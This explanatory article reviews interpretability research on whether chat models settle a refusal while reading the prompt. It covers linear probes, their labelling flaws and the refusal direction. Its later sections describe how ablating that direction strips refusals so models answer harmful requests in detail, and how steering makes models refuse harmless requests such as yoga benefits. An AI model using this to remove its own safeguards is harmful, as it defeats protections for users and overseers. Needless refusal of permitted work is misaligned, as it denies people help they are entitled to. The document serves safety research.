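# Whether language models compute a refusal before they write it

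## What it means to say a refusal is computed before the reply

A chat model is a program that answers requests by predicting its reply one small piece of text at a time. Nearly all chat models refuse some requests. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) defines refusal as declining to comply with a request that violates a usage policy, typically in a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that." Models also refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

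Language models learn to refuse through training. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes three stages. Developers first train a network to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text. They then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and finally on pairs of replies in which someone, usually a person, has marked one as better. In the textbook's example of such a pair, one reply declines to help with embezzlement, calling it a felony, and the other begins to explain fake expense reports. Training makes the first reply more probable.

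None of this shows where in the computation a given refusal comes from. The network may compute something about the request while processing the prompt that then leads to the refusal, or the refusal may form only as it writes the reply. Telling these apart requires access to the network's intermediate numbers, so most of the research uses models that their developers have published in full.

### From the prompt to the first word

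Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a number for each. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "thanks for all the", which becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. Each number selects a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. In OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, each vector had 12,288 entries.

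The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from about a dozen in small models to 96 or more in large ones. At each token position a layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network then transforms what has gathered there. The layer adds both results to the vector and overwrites nothing:

state after the layer = state before it + what attention adds + what the feedforward network adds

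*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. Researchers call the stream's value at one position and one layer the activation, the hidden state or just the state.

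Attention works only from a token back to the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". If the sentence continues "was too tired", "it" means the chicken, and if it continues "was too wide", "it" means the road. Neither ending is available at the position of "it", so the state there may hold something of both meanings. That state doesn't change when the ending arrives, so any resolution has to happen at a later position. The network scores how well each position matches every other, then sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero.

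A chat model's prompt wraps the user's request in fixed markers. The markers between the end of the request and the start of the reply are called template tokens. In Meta's Llama 2 chat model, for instance, a marker closes the user's instruction. The last request token is the end of the user's own words, and the last prompt token is the end of the template, just before the reply begins. Both positions matter in what follows. At either one, the model can attend to the whole request.

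The template tokens that follow a request can affect how often a model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, gave three models the plainly harmful requests of AdvBench, a public test set, with and without those tokens. Without them, refusals fell from 100 to 85.3 percent in Llama 2 7B, from 98 to 81.3 percent in Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, and from 96 to 58.9 percent in Llama 3 8B. Zhao and colleagues infer that the refusal signal may not form until the model reads the template tokens. But the models had always been trained with those tokens, so the unfamiliar format may have made them behave worse in general. The models also still refused most of the requests, so the template cannot fully account for refusal.

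The model processes the whole prompt, including the template, before it produces any of its reply. During this prompt pass, the system stores two vectors for each position and layer: a key, which later tokens use to find relevant material, and a value, which is the material they retrieve. The model then writes the reply one token at a time. At each step it looks back over everything in the store and adds one new entry per layer, as the survey *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes. A prompt of S tokens and a reply of T tokens therefore take up S + T stored positions.

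The first reply token comes from the network's state at the last prompt token. The network converts the top layer's output at that position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with four candidate words to follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

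A decoding method then picks a word using these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word, here "all", and gives the same text every time. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so "that" would be chosen about 8% of the time. A setting called temperature divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59, and at 0.1 to .95, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally probable. The chosen token is added to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next one.

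### What is true by construction

If a model under greedy decoding begins its reply with "Sorry", then "Sorry" had the highest score at the last prompt token, so the state there must already have favoured it. This is true without any experiment, and equally true of "Paris" as the first word of an answer about France. Jurafsky and Martin remark that the residual stream in the highest layers usually represents the coming token, because the network is trained to predict it. A researcher who finds a refusal in the top-layer state at the last prompt token may therefore have found little more than the upcoming word "Sorry". If the reply is sampled instead, we can conclude only that the state gave "Sorry" some probability, not necessarily the highest.

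Later tokens cannot change the state at an earlier position, so anything a researcher reads at a prompt position precedes the reply, whatever the reply turns out to be. Engineers rely on this property to reuse computation without introducing errors. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) describes how vLLM, a program for running language models, splits prompts into blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses the stored results when a new request begins with the same blocks.

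When a study reports a refusal signal "before generation", the word "before" adds no information. The study can show that the signal exists, and perhaps that it appears earlier than it had to, for example in a low layer or at the last token of the request, where the next token is a template marker and not the start of the reply.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, write that chat models without a reasoning stage must decide whether to refuse before generating their first response token, whereas reasoning models first write a reasoning trace, so a refusal can arise at many more points. The claim about chat models is trivially true of the first token, but whether it holds for the whole reply is an empirical question, and it could be false. Many replies open with "I", which leads as readily to "I can" as to "I cannot". *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026),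 a method for keeping refusals intact when a model samples at high temperature, therefore treats an opening "I" as undecided and generates more text before classifying the reply as a refusal.

### Four claims that need evidence

The weakest claim of interest is that the model's internal state predicts refusal. This means that a researcher can use only the activations at some position in the prompt to predict whether the model will refuse a new request, even when the first word of the reply would not reveal this. Researchers usually make the prediction with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations.

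Saying that the state represents harm is a further claim. In ordinary test data, the model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so a probe that separates the two groups might be detecting harm, the coming refusal, or only alarming vocabulary. To separate harm from wording, researchers can use harmless requests that contain violent verbs, such as Zhao and colleagues' question "how to kill the lights in my room?" They also need examples of the model's mistakes, both harmful requests it accepted and harmless ones it refused, to separate harm from refusal.

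Collu and colleagues say explicitly that a successful probe does not by itself establish that the model uses the information the probe finds. A network's state carries a great deal of information that plays no part in a particular output. For example, it probably reflects the language of the prompt, and a probe could rely on that if the harmful requests in a data set were in English more often than the harmless ones. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to remove part of the state (ablation) or add to it (steering) and see whether refusals change. Much of this work concerns a refusal direction, a single direction in the space of activations that appears to control whether the model refuses.

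The strongest claim is that the state determines the outcome. A signal might cause refusals by making them more likely, yet the outcome could still depend on which words are sampled first. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* shows how this can happen in practice. The method generates an opening greedily, checks whether it is a refusal, and generates a high-temperature reply only if it is not. Both use the same stored prompt pass. The check would be pointless unless the model sometimes complied under sampling when it refuses under greedy decoding.

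Studies also need to define refusal carefully. When Collu and colleagues tested models under adversarial prompts, they had to let replies run to 100 or 150 tokens, because the models frequently opened with a short disclaimer and then produced the harmful content. Zhao and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list of common refusals. This measure is standard and convenient, but it could count a disclaimer followed by full compliance as a refusal, and so make the first words seem to determine the outcome more than they do.

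One of these claims can be true while another is false. A state could represent harm but have no effect on the model's reply, and a direction could control refusal without representing harm.

### Two senses of "post-hoc"

People who doubt that models compute refusals in advance sometimes call the refusal text post-hoc, which can mean two things. It can mean that the refusal arises only after the model starts writing, so nothing it computed while processing the prompt amounted to a refusal. It can also mean that the reason given in the text is not what caused the refusal.

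A refusal can be computed early and still come with a false reason. For example, a model might refuse the question about killing the lights because the verb alone triggered a refusal during the prompt pass, then write that it is concerned for people's safety. A late refusal can also come with an accurate reason, as when a model starts a short story, reaches a scene that calls for working instructions for a weapon, and stops to say it will not supply them. Evidence from the prompt pass bears directly on when the refusal was computed. To test the stated reason with it, researchers must also identify which property of the request produced the refusal and compare that with what the model wrote.

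### Harmful requests and harmful intent

Studies in this field label requests rather than the people who make them. Zhao and colleagues take their harmful examples from public collections of harmful instructions and most of their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Collu and colleagues label prompts "refusable" or "compliant". A probe trained on such labels can learn at most how harmful a request is or how likely the model is to refuse it.

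A nurse and a poisoner might both ask which two medicines are dangerous together. If they use the same words and chat format, the prompt pass yields the same states for both, so no measurement of those states could reveal their different intents. A prompt may contain clues to intent, such as a stated purpose or a named victim, and a network might well represent those clues. Showing that it does would require pairs of requests that match in content but differ in evident purpose, and these data sets are not built from such pairs.

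### What the rival accounts predict

Four tests help to distinguish four accounts of refusal. In the table, "signal" means something a researcher can read from the model's states at prompt positions.

| Account | Harmful requests that the model accepts | Changes made only at prompt positions | Refusals that begin mid-reply | Repeated samples of one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt pass registers harm, and a settled refusal follows from it | Harm signal present, refusal signal weak | Changing either signal changes refusals | Rare | Same outcome nearly every time |
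| The prompt pass settles the refusal without representing harm | No harm signal; states resemble those of accepted harmless requests | Changing the refusal signal changes refusals | Rare | Same outcome nearly every time |
| The prompt pass sets the odds, and the first words settle the matter | Refusal signal often middling | The share of refusals shifts | Occasional | Mixed for borderline requests |
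| The refusal arises only in the writing | States look the same as for refused harmful requests | Little effect while the request stays legible | Common | Mixed, with the outcome following the words drawn |

The condition "while the request stays legible" matters because the model attends to the stored prompt as it generates each reply token. A change that damages the network's record of the request would therefore also reduce refusals that form entirely during the writing. An experimenter has to show that the model can still handle the request normally in other respects.

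Repeated sampling gives stronger evidence against an early decision than for one. Yamaguchi and colleagues, who apply it to reasoning traces, point out that getting the same outcome every time does not prove an early decision, because every continuation the model might write could end in the same refusal. But all the samples start from identical prompt states, so if some refuse and others comply, those states did not settle the outcome for that prompt.

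## Predicting a refusal from the model's state at the end of the prompt

Several research groups have fitted probes to the state at the last prompt token, and many of their scores are above 99 percent. These scores are the main evidence for the weakest of the four claims, that the state predicts refusal. How much a score means depends on what the labels record and where the test prompts come from.

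### How a linear probe works

A researcher starts with a set of prompts and a label for each, say 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "comply". The model processes every prompt, and the researcher saves its state at the last prompt token after one chosen layer. This state, h, holds between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers in the seven models that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* covers. The model itself stays unchanged throughout. The probe then computes

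p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w holds one weight for each number in h. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the products gives w · h, and adding the constant b gives the total z. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of a refusal. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until the probabilities are as close as possible to the labels. The weights define a direction in the space of states, and researchers call the probe linear because it measures how far each state lies along that direction. Statisticians call this method logistic regression.

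The probe has to be tested on prompts that weren't used to fit it. For Qwen2.5 7B, the probe in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* has 3,585 adjustable numbers and is trained on 1,000 prompts. With more adjustable numbers than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always match its training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore not evidence that the probe can predict refusals. Researchers usually fit a separate probe for each layer and compare their scores on new prompts to see at which layer the information becomes available.

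Accuracy, the share of prompts that the probe sorts correctly, depends on a cutoff, usually p = 0.5. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen accepted one, so it does not depend on a cutoff. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. A probe can rank requests well and still detect refusals badly at a given cutoff. Suppose three refused requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three accepted ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The refused request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.89. Halving all six scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the probe would then miss every refusal at a cutoff of 0.5.

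### Labels that describe the request

Collu and colleagues probed three open models: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Qwen3Guard (4 billion) and Qwen 3.6 (27 billion). They took harmful requests from five public collections and harmless ones from Alpaca. Because these collections differ in style as well as in harm, the researchers paired harmful requests with harmless ones and had another language model rewrite each in the style of the other. For example, the Alpaca instruction "Identify a song that describes the following situation" became a question starting "How can I", because the harmful request paired with it had that form.

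This gave them 4,982 "refusable" and 5,000 "compliant" prompts. They grouped the prompts by similarity and assigned whole groups to training, validation or testing, in the proportions 70, 15 and 15 percent, so that no test prompt would be a near copy of a training prompt. The linear probes then sorted the test prompts with these accuracies, in percent:

| Layer (block) | Llama 3.2 3B (28 blocks) | Qwen3Guard 4B (36 blocks) | Qwen 3.6 27B (64 blocks) |
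|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 88.2 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 90.2 | 93.8 |
| 8 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| 16 | 99.0 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| 28 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Last | 98.3 | 99.1 | 98.8 |

Scores pass 99 percent in the first half of the layers in all three models. Small neural networks, which can draw curved boundaries, did little better than the linear probes at their best layers. The researchers chose the best layer using the same test prompts that produced the score, so they treat the maximum as a description of those results, not a forecast for new data. Neighbouring layers differ so little that this hardly matters.

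The labels are a more serious problem. Collu and colleagues conclude that refusal is readable well before the final layer, but "refusable" does not mean that the model refused. They labelled each prompt by the collection it came from or, if it was a rewrite, by whether the instruction was to write something harmful or harmless. They describe a filter meant to keep only requests that a safety-trained model declines, but in the instructions they print, the judge is told to assess whether a prompt violates usage policies, with no mention of a reply. They also applied the filter before the rewriting. The five harmful collections supplied 3,620 requests, so at least 1,362 of the 4,982 refusable prompts must be unfiltered rewrites.

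The labels don't record whether the three probed models refused. If Llama had answered 200 of the harmful requests, predicting refusals for them would still have counted as correct. Collu and colleagues note that one model may answer a prompt that another refuses. They measured whether the model's state separates requests that violate a policy from ordinary ones. For Qwen3Guard, a positive result was nearly certain, because its developers built it as a guard model to classify content as safe or unsafe. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* uses it as one of three judges that label other models' replies.

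*Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) uses a similar probe to provide a warning signal during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task and can weaken its refusals. The probe, a logistic regression on the state at the final input token, reached an AUROC above 0.9 in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Early layers alone gave about 0.9. The most informative layer varied between models, so the researchers combined the scores from all layers into one.

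They call the property that their probe detects "harmful intent" and describe it in two ways, as a label on harmful and benign samples and as the probability that the model will give a harmful response. These differ when a model refuses harmful requests. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.33 percent of the requests in HEx-PHI, a public set of harmful instructions, so nearly every harmful request led to a harmless reply. A probe for harmful requests and a probe for harmful replies should disagree on almost all of them. Neither is a probe for refusal, though a probe for harmful requests comes close in a model that refuses nearly all of them.

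### Labels from the model's own replies

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* trains its probe on a better target, which is whether the model actually refused. Seven models answered the prompts under greedy decoding, and WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The probe then predicted that label from the model's state at the last prompt token. On 500 validation prompts, the AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996. The researchers used the same prompts to choose which layer to probe, which inflates the result slightly. The labels look reasonably sound, since WildGuard agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 48 of the 50 replies checked.

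The probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 on these labels, which it could not have done by recognising harmful requests alone. By the published counts, half of the 500 validation prompts were harmful, and Llama gave non-refusing replies to at least 301 of the 500, so it must have answered at least 51 harmful ones. A probe that only separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, even perfectly, would give the answered harmful prompts the same score as the refused ones, and its AUROC could not exceed about 0.92.

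So Llama's state also contains something that separates the harmful requests it refuses from the harmful requests it answers. This could be the coming refusal, a graded measure of how serious the request looks, or only the first word of the reply, and the probe cannot distinguish between them. But it does predict refusals reliably, at least for prompts like those it was trained on.

### How much the first layer already holds

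For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe's accuracy is 88.9 percent at the first block and 99.3 percent at the best one, block 10. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so nearly four fifths of the improvement over guessing is present after a single block. Later blocks still remove more than nine tenths of the remaining errors. On a test set of about 1,500 prompts, the probe made roughly 165 mistakes at block 1 and only 10 at block 10.

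The first layer of a model like Llama can do little to interpret a prompt. Its attention adds to the last position a weighted mixture of vectors, each of which depends on only one earlier token, so "kill" contributes the same vector whether the next words are about lights or people. The feedforward step can then respond to the mixture as a whole, but the model has not yet been able to build up the meaning of a phrase and pass it on. The probe's input at this layer is therefore close to a weighted list of the words in the prompt.

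An early signal therefore doesn't show early understanding. If something like a word list can reach 89 percent accuracy, then most of the test prompts can be classified by their vocabulary. The style-matched rewriting doesn't prevent this, because it changes the form of a request but not its topic, so a request about poison still has to mention poison.

The gain from later layers is more interesting, because the prompts a word list misclassifies should include those where meaning matters. If the roughly 155 corrected mistakes were mainly harmless requests with violent verbs and harmful requests in mild language, that would be good evidence that the middle layers compute something about what the request is for. But they could equally be prompts with rarer phrasings that a deeper layer represents more clearly. The accuracies alone can't distinguish these explanations, so somebody would have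 to check which prompts were classified differently.

### Test prompts from another source

Grouping similar prompts, as Collu and colleagues did, keeps near copies of training prompts out of the test set, but the training and test prompts still come from the same collections. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on prompts from different collections than the training prompts. They used seven open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters and fitted the classifiers mainly to the last layer's state at the last token.

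They trained one probe, for Google's Gemma 3 4B, on Alpaca and a harmful set called BeaverTailsEval. It correctly classified 99.6 percent of new prompts from those two sets. But it classified only 29.5 percent of prompts from HarmBench, another public collection of harmful requests, as harmful, and 34.2 percent of those from AdvBench. When they replaced BeaverTailsEval with ForbiddenQuestions in training, the HarmBench and AdvBench figures were 7.5 and 11.9 percent.

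HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so 29.5 percent is a hit rate at a fixed cutoff, not an AUROC. A new cutoff can repair the probe when scores on unfamiliar prompts are lower across the board, as in the example with the halved scores, but it can't repair every failure. When ForbiddenQuestions was the harmful training set, the probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged none of the HarmBench requests but 10.2 percent of the harmless requests in Dolly, a set of everyday instructions. Some harmless requests therefore scored higher than every harmful one, so no cutoff would catch any harmful request without also flagging those harmless ones.

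The phrasing of the requests in each data set likely explains this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most Alpaca entries and most HarmBench requests are instructions. A probe that had learned to recognise questions would score almost perfectly on ForbiddenQuestions and Alpaca but classify most HarmBench requests as harmless. More generally, suppose that the state contained one number for harm and another for phrasing, and that in the training data both were high for every harmful request and low for every harmless one. A probe could fit the labels equally well using either number or both, and nothing in the training procedure would favour the number for harm.

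Wang and colleagues ran two further checks. The first was a baseline that classified new prompts without access to the model, using only how often each word or short run of words occurred in the harmful and harmless training prompts. Its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was mostly above 95 percent, while the probes scored above 98 percent. The usual test is therefore too easy to show whether the probes rely on anything besides words, though this result doesn't prove that they rely on words.

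For the second check, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The Gemma 3 4B probe, fitted to Alpaca and AdvBench, correctly classified only 24.4 percent of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same innocent content into different sentence patterns, the probe's accuracy rose to 82.7 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 20.6 and 96.0 percent. Only the phrasing differed between the two sets, so the probes must have depended heavily on it.

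These altered prompts call for some caution. GPT-4o was instructed to replace harmful words with innocent ones that sound or look similar, and was given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. Some of the results must read like nonsense, and it isn't clear how a good harm detector should classify nonsense. The probes' training data also contained no harmless requests phrased in the style of AdvBench, so it gave no basis for separating phrasing from harm.

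The failure comes from the probe and its training data, and it doesn't show that the model cannot recognise harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models were right on 96.5 to 100 percent of the prompts in four data sets, including HarmBench. However, a model asked to judge a request may compute something that it doesn't compute when it is only asked to answer. The depth of the probe also made some difference. For Qwen2.5 14B, the hit rate on AdvBench rose from 32.5 percent with a first-layer probe to 46.0 percent with a middle-layer probe, so the middle layers added information that carried over to AdvBench, but the probe still missed more than half of the prompts.

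### Register and danger

These results support a broader objection that the direction a probe finds tracks register rather than danger. Register is the tone and form typical of a kind of text. Collections of harmful requests have a recognisable register because people wrote the requests to test whether models would refuse. The requests are blunt, name the offence and rarely give context. Someone who really wanted dangerous help might write politely and at length. A probe that tracks register would miss that request, and it would wrongly flag a tasteless joke.

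Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested part of this objection. Kwon, an independent researcher working mostly with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, fitted a probe to AdvBench and Alpaca and then applied it to XSTest. This public set contains unsafe requests and harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). If the probe responded only to alarming words, it should give both groups high scores. The harmless requests averaged 0.21 and the unsafe ones 0.49, with an AUROC of 0.79. Only 12 percent of the harmless requests scored above 0.5.

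Kwon's conclusion that the probe detects harm is stronger than the results support. An AUROC of 0.79 is far better than chance, so the probe must be responding to more than alarming vocabulary. But the same kind of probe scored at least 0.990 on AdvBench against Alpaca in all four of Kwon's small models, and the fall to 0.79 suggests that much of that performance came from easy differences between the two sets. The low rate of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it looks. AdvBench requests averaged 0.97 while unsafe XSTest requests averaged only 0.49, which implies that the probe gives unfamiliar phrasing low scores whether or not the request is harmful.

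Kwon also trained the probe on harmful requests from several sources. It then detected more of the unsafe requests, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that it flagged rose from 12 to 64 percent. Wang and colleagues, using other models and training sets, had found rates of 40 to 80 percent on the same harmless prompts. Adding variety to the harmful examples evidently isn't enough. A probe probably also needs harmless training examples with the same vocabulary and form as the harmful ones, so that it doesn't learn to treat those features as signs of harm.

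In another experiment, Kwon varied harm and alarming words independently and reports that the model's representation of harm did not depend on the keywords. This only partly answers the register objection, because register includes more than vocabulary, and sentence form misled the probes of Wang and colleagues. The evidence best fits the view that the directions these probes find reflect both harm and the wording of the training data, in proportions that vary with that data.

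A probe that responds to wording might still predict the model's refusals correctly. Models do refuse harmless requests that sound bad, and Kwon found a smaller but real effect of alarming words on refusals. If a model's refusals partly depend on how a request sounds, a probe that ignored this would predict them less accurately. A probe that flags the Python question is wrong about the danger, but it still predicts the refusal correctly if the model declines to answer. Testing whether the probe and the model make mistakes on the same prompts requires labels from the model's own replies to prompts such as those in XSTest, and most of these studies used labels that describe the request.

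### Readable information and used information

Even a probe that predicts refusals perfectly may have found something that plays no part in producing them. Wang and colleagues found that probes worked about as well on base models, which have learned only to predict text, as on chat models. A probe on the base version of Gemma 3 4B was 99.2 percent accurate on familiar data, and one on the chat version was 99.6 percent accurate. On AdvBench, the probes recognised 33.1 and 34.2 percent of the requests, respectively. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe on the base model did slightly better on both tests than the one on the chat model.

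A base model has had no refusal training. If its state separates harmful from harmless requests as well as the refusal-trained model's does, that training cannot have created the separation. A probe's score of 99 percent on these labels is then no evidence that the model has computed a refusal. One would expect a network that has learned to predict many kinds of text to make this distinction already. Refusal training may have connected this distinction to the reply, or may have built on something else, and the probe would score the same in both cases.

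Kwon looked for a single direction that tracks the decision to refuse. No direction scored above 0.73, and adding these directions to the model's state did not change its behaviour. In the Qwen models, however, a full linear probe decoded the decision with a score of about 0.85.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues have withdrawn one of their own probe results. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) studied how four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters respond to requests in disguised text, and used a probe to try to explain the refusals. The data were 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones matched by theme, which should have removed most differences of topic. The harmful requests were still longer, at 86.0 characters on average against 73.8, and length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654. A probe on these data therefore has to score above 0.654, not just above 0.5, before its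 result can count as evidence that it detects content.

They also found that a standard significance test was too lenient. The test shuffles the labels many times and measures how often a probe does as well by luck. The probe passed for 14 of 15 disguises. The researchers then compared its scores with those for disguises that the model demonstrably could not read, where any apparent signal had to come from something other than the content. The probe passed this stricter test for only two of the 15. They also report losing a result because they had scored a probe on items it had been fitted to, so it recognised the individual items and not the property they shared.

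Zhang and colleagues' measurements of behaviour don't depend on the probe. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92 percent of the harmful requests and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Under one disguise, it refused 99 percent of both. The model's state may no longer have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may have held the distinction without this affecting whether the model refused. A sound probe might help to answer this question, which they list among those they could not resolve.

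## The refusal direction and what changing it shows

Probes only read a model's state. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) changed that state in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction that stopped most refusals of harmful requests when removed and made the model refuse harmless requests when added.

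### Finding the direction

The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its states. For a given token position and layer, they averaged the states for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This is the difference of means. Since r is the vector from one average to the other, it isn't fitted to labels as a probe's weights are. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1 in the same direction.

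Every position and layer gives a different r. Arditi and colleagues considered only the template tokens, of which Llama 3 8B has five, so its 32 layers gave 160 candidates. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind, looking only at the probabilities for the first reply token. Models tend to open refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot" in Llama 3. They chose the candidate whose removal made these openings least likely after harmful requests. Adding the candidate also had to make these openings likely after harmless requests, and removing it had to leave the model's response to harmless requests nearly unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might represent little more than the opening word.

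In nine of the 13 models, the chosen direction came from the last prompt token, and in both Llama 3 models it came from the token right after the request. The layers ranged from about a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model. Because the researchers selected these directions for their effect on refusal, they may not be the ones that best separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

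### Ablation and steering in two dimensions

Ablation removes the part of a state h that lies along the direction, and steering adds the whole difference of means:

ablation: h' = h − (h · r̂) r̂

steering: h' = h + r

Suppose a state held only two numbers, and the average state was (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the state (5, 5) has a component along r̂ of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Ablation subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. A harmless request with the state (2, 1) has a component of 2, and ablation also leaves it at (0.8, −0.6), so the two requests can no longer be told apart. Steering adds r to the harmless request's original state, which moves it from (2, 1) to (5, 5), the same state the harmful request had before ablation.

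Real states have thousands of numbers, and ablation changes them along only one direction, so the model can still distinguish a request about poison from one about yoga.

Subtracting r would also move the harmful request, from (5, 5) to (2, 1), but would push the harmless one to (−1, −3), far from where any ordinary request lies. Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction stopped refusals about as well as ablation but did more damage to the model's other output. When Llama 3 8B predicted its own ordinary replies, its error was 0.195 unaltered, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction.

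### The effect on refusals

The main test used greedy decoding and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection. The unaltered models refused nearly all of the requests, and ablation reduced refusals in every model family. For Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95 to 1 percent. The share that a safety classifier judged safe fell less, from 97 to 15 percent, because a reply can avoid refusing without being harmful. For example, one altered model that was asked for proof that the Earth is flat explained that the Earth is round.

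Steering had the opposite effect, making models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga and said yoga could be dangerous. In a later replication, Llama 3.1 8B refused 99 of 100 harmless requests under steering. Without steering it refused none, excluding false matches for refusal phrases.

After ablation, the models answered harmful requests in detail, so they could evidently still read them. Most of their scores on general tests hardly changed. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, compared with 79.9 percent before. So ablation did not reduce refusals merely by damaging the models. An altered Llama 3 8B could also still write a standard refusal sentence when asked to repeat it, which shows that ablation did not simply block the usual words of refusal.

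These results show that the direction helps cause refusal, but it may not be the only cause. Without the direction, Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 79.9 percent of HarmBench requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request). With its default system prompt, which asks for safe answers, the figure was only 22.6 percent. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 62.9 and 4.4 percent. Something in these models could still prevent harmful replies without the direction. The same system prompt produced no such drop in harmful replies from Qwen models.

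Arditi and colleagues also leave open what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes its effect, and they allow that it could represent harm or danger. Later work tests this possibility by looking for a separate harmfulness direction. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful requests also activate the refusal direction in base models, which agrees with the probe results on base models. This suggests that refusal training put a distinction the model already made to a new use.

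### When the change takes effect

Arditi and colleagues applied ablation at every layer and steering at one layer. They applied both at every token position, including those in the reply. They show that ablation is equivalent to a permanent change in the model's weights, which the model uses for every token it reads or writes.

Ablating the refusal direction could stop a refusal in several ways. It changes the state at the last prompt token, and so the first word of the reply. It changes the keys and values from the prompt that the model uses as it writes. It also changes the states at the reply's own positions, where a model that had begun to comply might otherwise have switched to refusing. Which of these changes stopped the refusal can't be determined from the finished replies. Ablation would remove even a refusal that formed entirely during the writing, if it depended on the same direction.

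However, the scores that the researchers used to choose their directions show that changing the prompt pass is enough to change how the reply begins. These scores isolate the prompt pass because they use only the probabilities of the first reply token. Before ablation, the model gave a typical refusal opening a probability of at least 50 percent on every harmful request in this test. Afterwards, the average log-odds of such an opening ranged from −4.2 to −14.4 across the 13 models, which corresponds to a probability of about 1.4 percent or less. The researchers picked the best candidate on these same prompts, so the figures somewhat overstate its effect, but the drop is too large for that to matter much.

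What happens in the rest of the reply is still unknown. A test could remove the direction only while the model processes the prompt, restore normal processing for the reply, and check whether the full reply still complied. If the model complied about as often as under ordinary ablation, the states at the prompt positions would be what matters. If it often began to comply and then refused, the direction's value during writing would matter too.

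The opposite test would leave the model's processing of the prompt unchanged and remove the direction only from the first reply token onward. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3 would still begin with its usual "I", and the test would show whether "cannot" still followed.

Such tests are technically feasible. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, makes its changes only while the model processes the prompt. Refusal research has mostly kept to the original design of removing the direction at every layer and token position, as *From Latents to Wires* (2026) does with Qwen and GLM models.

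Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing whether position matters. In an experiment where another question followed the request, they first applied the refusal direction only to the request's tokens. This had almost no effect in Qwen2, so they applied it to all the input tokens, including the template. The weak first result fits their suggestion that the refusal signal may not form before the template. But Arditi and colleagues' method measures the direction at template tokens, and the model may not use the same direction at earlier positions.

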